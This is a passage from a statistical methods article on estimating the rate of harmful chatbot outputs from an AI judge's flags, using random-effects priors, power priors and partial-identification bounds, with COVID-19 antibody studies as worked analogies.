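| Same error rates in every study | 0.7–1.9% | 0–1.8% |
| Error rates vary, weak prior on the spread | 0.2–16.8% | 0–16.0% |
| Error rates vary, stronger prior on the spread | 0.3–2.4% | 0.1–2.1% |

Only 1.5% of people tested positive, but the infection rate could still have been 16% if the test missed nine in ten infections. Three studies were too few to rule out a large spread in sensitivity between studies, so the model allowed a sensitivity as low as 6.5% in Santa Clara. Gelman and Carpenter did not believe the test could be that poor, so they put a stronger prior on the spread. Under this prior, the sensitivity in a new study would typically be between 78% and 87%, and the upper limit on the infection rate fell from 16% to 2.1%.

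The lower limit of the prevalence estimate depends on specificity. Even with the stronger prior, the false-positive rate in Santa Clara could have been as high as 1.3%, which would explain most of the positive tests. Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data were consistent with both the original claims and almost no infections.

AI developers face the same two problems when harm is rare. If the false-positive rate could be close to the flagged rate, there may be hardly any harm, and if sensitivity could be very low, there may be many times more harm than the judge flags.

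### Predicting a new setting

The confidence interval for a judge's average sensitivity across several validation sets is also too narrow for new traffic. It describes the average setting, and the new traffic is a single setting that may be far from average. In Gelman and Carpenter's analysis with the weak prior, the interval was 56% to 95% for average sensitivity and 6.5% to 100% for sensitivity in Santa Clara.

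The right input is the predictive distribution for a new setting. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, explain that a 95% prediction interval should contain the true value in a similar new study 95% of the time. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula for k studies:

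μ̂ ± t·√(τ̂² + SE(μ̂)²)

Here μ̂ is the estimated average, SE(μ̂) is its standard error, and t comes from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. As the number of studies grows, SE(μ̂) shrinks towards zero but τ̂ does not.

Suppose a developer has ten validation sets, each with 200 harmful outputs, and finds an average sensitivity of 0.912 and a τ of 0.8. The interval for the average runs from 0.86 to 0.95, and the prediction interval from 0.60 to 0.99. With four sets, the prediction interval would run from 0.18 to almost 1.

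The interval is so wide with four sets because τ is hard to estimate from so few settings. If a judge's true sensitivities in four settings had a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logit scale, the 95% interval for τ would run from about 0.45 to 3. With ten settings, it would still run from 0.55 to 1.5. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* adds that, with few studies, it is also hard to justify assuming a normal distribution for the variation between them.

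### Where τ can come from

A developer can estimate τ by converting the sensitivity in each setting to a logit, calculating the variance of the logits, and subtracting the average sampling variance. The three antibody studies detected 78 of 85, 27 of 37 and 25 of 35 known infections. The variance of their logits is 0.71 and the average sampling variance is 0.14, so τ is √0.57, or about 0.75. The 0.8 in the running example is therefore realistic for a laboratory test, although an AI judge could vary more or less.

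For a judge, the settings could be validation sets from different sources, outputs from different models, or categories of harm. The choice greatly affects how much the judge's accuracy appears to vary. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Gemma 4 31B judged answers from two smaller models. Youden's J on mathematics was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, but on biology it was only 0.18 for the first model. A developer who compared the two models on mathematics alone would have badly underestimated how much the judge's accuracy could change. Landesberg and Narayan report an average J of 0.41 on chat preferences but 0.05 on code correctness.

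*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) shows a similar contrast for safety judges. It tested seven judges on about 35,000 replies to risky Chinese-language requests, which the researchers had disguised in 21 ways. Six of the seven look fairly stable across categories of harm, disagreeing with the reference labels on 14% to 24% of replies in every category. Error rates vary much more across disguises. The median judge had a false-positive rate of about 8% overall, but 42% when the request came in fragments that the model had to piece together, a difference of 2.2 on the logit scale. Other AI models supplied most of the reference labels, with experts checking samples, and ordinary traffic probably varies less than deliberate disguises do. Even so, the result suggests that a τ above 1 for the false-positive rate is plausible.

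*A Coin Flip for Safety* has at least 105 labelled outputs for each combination of four models and five attacks, but the spread in that data applies only to the hard subset of outputs that another judge had flagged.

The settings used to estimate the spread in judge accuracy should differ from one another in the way that the new traffic may differ from the validation set. A developer preparing for a new release needs the spread across models, ideally across its own earlier releases. For a developer moving from curated sets to real traffic, the spread among several curated sets could be far too small, since all of them may contain too many hard negatives.

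### Discounting the validation data

A developer can also widen the prior by giving the validation data less weight. Medical statisticians do this with a power prior when they reuse data from an old clinical trial:

prior ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a₀ × initial prior

The exponent a₀ ranges from 0, which ignores the old data, to 1, which counts them in full. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains that n old cases count as a₀ × n cases, and that critics mainly complain that a₀ is hard to choose.

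This is closely related to adding τ. In the running example, a τ of 0.8 widens the interval for sensitivity about as much as counting the 200 harmful outputs as 18. With the same τ, even a much larger validation set would count as only about 20 harmful outputs.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a similar limit. The aim is to predict new data as accurately as possible, and the best effective number of old cases, E, satisfies:

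1/E = 1/N₀ + 2D/d

N₀ is the number of old cases, d is the number of parameters (one for a sensitivity), and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the old and new distributions differ. If D is zero, the old data should count in full. Otherwise E cannot exceed d/(2D), however large the old data set is. For the running example's sensitivities of 0.912 and 0.717, D is 0.117, so the formula would count the 200 harmful outputs as about four.

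The developer could not calculate the best exponent in practice, because it depends on D, which depends on the new sensitivity. But a rough guess at D may be enough, since Reznik finds that doubling the best exponent reduces accuracy only slightly. Using a large, incompatible data set at full weight is much worse, and can give poorer predictions than using no old data.

Some methods estimate a₀ from how well the old and new data agree. According to *ANPP* (2024), one such method has the drawback that its estimate of a₀ tends to zero as the data grow if the two sets differ at all. A developer without new labels has a more basic problem, because the flagged rate reveals very little about the judge's new sensitivity and so leaves almost nothing to compare with the old figure.

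The flagged rate is more informative about false positives. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes a prior that mixes an informative component with a vague one and adjusts their weights to fit the new data. Suppose the developer gives 90% of the weight to the validation set's false-positive rate of 2.55% and 10% to a uniform distribution between 0 and 100%. Once the traffic shows the false-positive rate is at most 0.34%, nearly all the weight moves to the uniform part.

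### Shifting the prior

A power prior widens the distribution but leaves its centre in the same place, unless the discount is so heavy that the initial prior takes over. That is reasonable if the developer has no idea whether the new sensitivity is higher or lower than the old one. Often the direction is predictable, though, as with a set of blatant harmful examples and hard negatives. The developer can then move the centre by an amount δ as well:

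logit Se_d ~ Normal(logit Se_v − δ, s² + τ²)

Suppose the developer in the running example lowers the centre of the sensitivity prior by 1 on the logit scale, from 0.912 to 0.79, and the centre of the false-positive rate prior by 2, from 2.55% to 0.35%. These shifts are smaller than the true differences of 1.4 and 2.6, but with a τ of 0.8 for both priors, the 95% intervals include the true values. Without the shift, the interval for the false-positive rate would need a τ of 1.3 to include the true value.

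The size of the shift is also a judgement. For a validation set of clear examples of both classes, the threefold inflation of the diagnostic odds ratio in medical studies is a rough guide. The logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio is the logit of sensitivity plus the logit of specificity, so a threefold inflation means that this sum is too high by ln 3, or about 1.1. This guide does not suit a set with many hard negatives. Comparing judge accuracy on earlier curated sets with accuracy on random samples of the developer's own traffic would be a better basis for the estimate.

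### Why more traffic stops helping

In the variance formula for the corrected harm rate, τ adds to the uncertainty about each error rate. For sensitivity:

Var(Se) ≈ [Se(1 − Se)]²·(s² + τ²)

Var(Sp) has the same form, with its own s and τ. Labelling more validation outputs shrinks s, but neither more labels nor more traffic affects τ.

The variance formula is unreliable when the estimate is close to zero, as in the running example, so a full Bayesian calculation is better. In effect, it keeps only the pairs of sensitivity and false-positive rate that could have produced the observed flagged rate, and finds the harm rate each pair implies. If all harm rates are equally likely beforehand and τ is 0.8 for sensitivity and 1.3 for the false-positive rate, with no shift, then 10,000 judged outputs give a 95% interval for the harm rate of about 0.01% to 0.40%. A million outputs give about 0.01%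 to 0.34%, and further traffic hardly narrows the interval.

The table shows how the result depends on τ for the false-positive rate when the traffic is unlimited. The true harm rate is 0.20%.

| τ for the false-positive rate | Median harm rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.00–0.05% |
| 0.8 | 0.07% | 0.00–0.24% |
| 1.3 | 0.13% | 0.01–0.34% |
| 2.0 | 0.21% | 0.01–0.40% |

If τ were zero, the developer would be confident that the harm rate is at most a quarter of its true value. As τ grows, the upper limit rises ever more slowly, because the harm rate cannot exceed the flagged rate divided by the sensitivity, even if every flag is correct. A larger τ for sensitivity would raise that maximum, as it did in Santa Clara.

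### The objection that τ is a guess

One objection is that the developer has to make τ up. There are few settings to estimate it from, so the prior largely determines the answer. Gelman and Vehtari checked this for the Santa Clara model with the weak prior by slightly strengthening and weakening the prior and the data in turn. The estimated infection rate was about eight times as sensitive to the prior as to the data. A developer could abuse this by choosing a small τ to make a low harm rate look certain, or a large τ to dismiss a worrying result as noise.

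Gelman and Carpenter reply that any analysis of such data depends on an assumption about the spread. Pooling the validation studies assumes that the spread, τ, is exactly zero. The standard correction for AI judges, as Lee and colleagues present it, makes the same assumption, but the evidence from judges contradicts it.

This reply is a persuasive argument against zero, but it doesn't establish which other value is right. Gelman and Carpenter therefore repeated the analysis with a range of priors on the spread. The median infection rate barely changed, but the upper limit became very high unless the prior kept the spread in sensitivity fairly small. In the running example, the median changes too, from 0.01% to 0.21%. A developer should therefore publish results for several values of τ and choose the main value before seeing the flagged rate. A developer unwilling to choose any distribution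 can report bounds instead.

Labelling some of the traffic is still much more informative than any choice of τ. The earlier design with 10,000 labels needs no τ and gave an interval of 0.16% to 0.27%.

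## How far bounds on the harm rate should widen

A developer can assume a range for each error rate, instead of choosing a prior, and report the range of harm rates consistent with the flagged rate. Economists call this partial identification. It does not show which harm rates within the range are more likely.

### From ranges of error rates to a range of harm rates

With f for the false-positive rate (1 − Sp), the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes:

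θ = (p − f) / (Se − f)

For a given flagged rate p, the harm rate falls as f rises if p is below Se, because more of the flags are then false alarms. It also falls as Se rises if p is above f, because the judge then misses less harm. The upper bound on the harm rate therefore comes from the lowest values of f and Se, and the lower bound comes from their highest values.

In the running example, the judge flags 0.338% of traffic. If sensitivity is at least 0.69 and the developer assumes nothing about false positives, setting f to zero gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 0.338% / 0.69 = 0.49%. The lower bound is zero, because every flag could be a false alarm.

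Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that this upper bound is the tightest possible for a judge with two verdicts without further assumptions. They also prove that, without limits on the judge's accuracy, the flagged rate is consistent with any harm rate from 0 to 100%, because Youden's J could be zero. Adding judges does not solve this, because their mistakes may overlap.

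Their worked example has 1,000 responses, of which experts considered 65% toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of them, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%. If the true sensitivity and specificity are at least this high, the toxicity rate is between 49.7% and 70.7%. Using the lower confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity instead widens the range to 46.8–74.4%. The labels came from the same 1,000 responses, so the wider range allows for sampling error but not for a change in case mix.

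*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also puts ranges on a judge's error rates, but uses them to make a single estimate more stable. It computes 75% intervals for the error rates from labels on the same model's outputs, then finds the most likely harm rate with the error rates kept inside those intervals. Such narrow ranges reduce noise, but they would be a poor choice for a developer worried about new traffic.

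### Stoye's bounds on infection rates

This approach can follow an example from epidemiology. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities had tested few people, and nobody knew exactly how sensitive the tests were. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, assumed that sensitivity was between 70% and 95%, that there were no false positives, and that infected people were at least as likely to get tested as others. Under these assumptions, the infection rate in Illinois on 16 March 2020 could have been anywhere from almost zero to 13%.

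The bounds allow sensitivity to vary, as long as it stays within the range. Stoye notes that tests may be less sensitive in people without symptoms and advises users to consider this when they set the limits of that range. The method also works with imperfect specificity by applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the people tested.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) had earlier put limits on a different quantity, assuming that between 60% and 90% of negative results are correct. Stoye objects that this assumption determines much of the answer in advance. If at least 10% of negative results are wrong, then at least 10% of the people tested are infected, even if nobody tests positive. And if up to 40% could be wrong, the upper bound can never fall below 40%. For Illinois on the same day, the upper bound was 46%.

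The objection is even stronger when harm is rare. Almost all outputs are then unflagged, so a limit on the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful is nearly a limit on the harm rate. A developer who allowed for a share as high as 1% would get an upper bound of at least 1%, however few outputs the judge flagged.

### Deriving the ranges from a limit on case mix

Stoye took the range for sensitivity from medical studies. An AI developer can derive one from an assumption about how much the case mix has changed. Let aₖ be the share of harmful validation outputs that are of kind k, bₖ the same share among harmful deployment outputs, and mₖ the judge's miss rate on that kind. Assume that no kind is more than Λ times as common in deployment as in validation, so that bₖ ≤ Λ·aₖ. Then:

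deployment miss rate = Σ bₖ·mₖ ≤ Λ·Σ aₖ·mₖ = Λ × validation miss rate

The developer does not have to list the kinds or know the judge's miss rate on each. The deployment miss rate reaches the limit only if every kind the judge ever misses is Λ times as common in deployment as in validation.

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) applies the same inequality to a classifier's overall error rate on new data. This section applies it to harmful and harmless outputs separately. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar limit to extend a randomised trial's result to a wider population. It lets each outcome become up to Λ times as common or as rare, and proves that in the worst case each outcome's frequency is either multiplied or divided by Λ.

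For harmless outputs, it is better to set the two limits separately. If every kind is between L and U times as common among harmless deployment outputs as among harmless validation outputs, then:

L × validation false-positive rate ≤ deployment false-positive rate ≤ U × validation false-positive rate

The running example shows why a single Λ would be too crude. In its curated validation set, the shares compare with those in traffic as follows:

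| Kind of output | Share of its class in validation | Share of its class in deployment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, ordinary topics | 20% | 70% | 3.5 |
| Harmful, sensitive topics | 80% | 30% | 0.375 |
| Harmless, ordinary topics | 50% | 98.1% | 1.96 |
| Harmless, sensitive topics | 50% | 1.9% | about 1/26 |

Harmless outputs on sensitive topics are 26 times rarer in traffic than in validation, but no kind of harmless output is even twice as common in traffic.

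The judge misses 8.8% of the harmful validation outputs. With Λ = 3.5, it misses at most 30.8% in deployment, so its sensitivity is at least 0.69 (the true value is 0.717). With L = 1/26, its false-positive rate is at least 2.55% / 26, or about 0.1% (the true value is 0.195%). The upper bound on the harm rate is then:

(0.00338 − 0.00098) / (0.692 − 0.00098) = 0.35%

The range is 0 to 0.35%, which contains the true rate of 0.2%. The ordinary correction gave −2.5% from the same labels.

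No choice of U would raise the lower bound above zero, because the false-positive rate on this validation set is already higher than the flagged rate. The developer would need a validation set whose harmless outputs are more like deployment traffic. With harmless outputs from a random sample of earlier traffic, the measured false-positive rate would be about 0.195%. If U were 1.5, the false-positive rate in deployment could be at most 0.29%, and the harm rate would be at least 0.05%.

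These calculations treat the validation rates as exact. With only 200 harmful and 500 harmless validation outputs, the miss rate could be as high as 13.6% and the false-positive rate as low as 1.5%. Using those confidence limits raises the upper bound from 0.35% to about 0.54%. Ten times as many labels would lower it to about 0.40%.

The derivation also assumes that the judge treats each kind of output as it did before. If an update changes the judge itself, the developer has to set a range directly for the change in its error rates. *Semiparametric Regression for Misclassified Competing Risks Data* (2026) does this for medical records that may give the wrong cause of an event, by varying the odds of an error in the main study relative to the odds in the outside validation data.

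### Harms missing from the validation set

If a kind of harm occurs in deployment but not in validation, no finite Λ covers it. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) handles such cases with a separate term in its error bound. The term is at most the share of new data that lies outside the range of the old data.

The same can be done for sensitivity. Let ε be the share of harmful deployment outputs whose kind is missing from the validation set, and assume that the judge misses all of them. With Λ now covering only the remaining harmful outputs:

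deployment sensitivity ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − Λ × validation miss rate)

If ε is 20%, the sensitivity in the running example could be as low as 0.55, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.35% to 0.43%. If ε is 50%, the upper bound is 0.70%.

A developer cannot estimate ε from the flagged rate, because a kind of harm that the judge always misses produces no flags. Past user reports give a rough estimate. If 3 of the last 30 harmful outputs that users reported were of a kind missing from the validation set at the time, ε might be about 10%, although a sample that small is consistent with anything up to about 27%. Users may also miss the same harms as the judge, which would make the estimate too low.

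A developer can set tighter bounds when the validation data don't cover a recognisable part of the traffic, such as a new language, because it can measure that part's share of the traffic without labels. Ameur and colleagues estimate the rate in the part that the data cover, then allow any rate from 0 to 100% in the rest. In their example, 20% of an agent's attempts at tasks had no validation data, so the bounds on its success rate were 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from the agent's short attempts gave 43.1%, which is outside the bounds.

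When harm is rare, even a small gap in the validation set can account for most of the upper bound. If 1% of the chatbot's traffic is in a language that the validation set lacks, and all of it could be harmful, the upper bound rises from 0.35% to about 1.3%. Ameur and colleagues also allow a narrower range for the missing part. If the developer can justify assuming that at most 3% of outputs in that language are harmful, the same rate as on sensitive topics, the upper bound rises only to 0.37%.

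Missing kinds of harmless output matter less for the upper bound. At worst, the judge never flags them, which cannot raise the bound above 0.49%, because that figure already allows for no false positives.

### Choosing the limits

The limits for harmless outputs are easier to set, because the developer can estimate their case mix from unlabelled traffic. In the running example, this gives a ratio of 1/25 for sensitive topics, close to the true 1/26.

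But L is also the more dangerous limit to get wrong. If the developer assumed that no harmless kind was less than a tenth as common as in validation, the false-positive rate would be at least 0.255%, and the upper bound would be 0.12%, well below the true harm rate. With a limit of a seventh, the false-positive rate would exceed the flagged rate, so no harm rate would fit and the developer would know that the assumption was wrong. Any limit between about 1/12.7 and 1/7.5 gives a range that excludes the true harm rate with no sign of the error. A developer who is unsure of L should calculate the upper bound with a false-positive rate of zero, which raises it only from 0.35% to 0.49%.

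Λ depends more on judgement, because the mix of harmful outputs is unknown. The table shows how the upper bound changes with it.

| Λ for harmful outputs | Lowest sensitivity | Upper bound, L = 1/26 | Upper bound, no limit on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.29% | 0.41% |
| 3.5 | 0.69 | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.43% | 0.60% |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.81% | 1.14% |
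| 11 | 0.03 | 7.7% | 10.6% |

The bound changes slowly at first, so it hardly matters whether Λ is 2 or 3.5. It then rises steeply, and once Λ reaches 11.4 (one divided by the validation miss rate), the judge could be missing all the harm.

A developer can judge whether a limit is plausible by comparing it with features it has recorded. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) leaves out one observed variable at a time, measures how much the weights change, and uses that change as a benchmark for an unrecorded variable. A developer could ask whether any unrecorded feature of harmful outputs is likely to differ between validation and traffic as much as topic does, though the comparison cannot rule out such a feature.

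Adjusting for recorded features first leaves less bias for the limit to cover. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) lets observed features differ by any amount between the sample and the target population, and limits only the bias that those features do not explain. In the running example, the developer could compute a range for each topic group and weight the results by traffic. If no kind of output within a group becomes more than 1.2 times as common or as rare within its class, the overall harm rate is between 0.14% and 0.27%. If the limit is 1.5, the range is 0.05% to 0.39%. The adjustment therefore helps a lot when the mix of outputs within each group is stable, but with a limit of 1.5 its upper bound is higher than the 0.35% from the unsplit calculation.

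Instead of committing to one Λ, a developer can also report the value at which a conclusion would fail, which Asiaee and colleagues call the tipping point. For the claim that the harm rate is below 0.5%, the tipping point is about 5.9 with L = 1/26 and about 3.7 with no limit on false positives. Readers can then decide whether a change that large is believable.

As with τ, the developer should choose the limits before seeing the result. Ameur and colleagues apply a similar rule to a limit on how much several judges' mistakes overlap. They require that limit to come from outside evidence or a range fixed in advance. Otherwise, they would publish only a curve showing how the answer depends on the limit.

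### When a range is too wide

Whether a range is too wide depends on the question. Stoye's range for the share of Italy's population infected as of 24 April 2020 ran from 0.3% to 17%, which is too wide for planning hospital beds. But even if 17% had been infected, the number of deaths implied that at least 0.26% of infected people had died, enough to reject the claim that COVID-19 was no deadlier than influenza.

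A range of 0 to 0.35% for the harm rate supports a claim that the rate is below 0.5%, but not a claim that the chatbot causes any harm. It also can't show that a new release is safer if both releases' ranges start at zero, because the ranges then overlap. Comparing midpoints would hide this overlap. When Ameur and colleagues ranked simulated agents by the midpoints of their ranges, they never recovered the right order in 1,000 attempts, but the sets of possible ranks based on the full ranges always contained the true ranks.

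If the range is too wide to support the decision, the developer needs fresh labels. Lowering Λ until the range looks useful would hide the uncertainty without reducing it.
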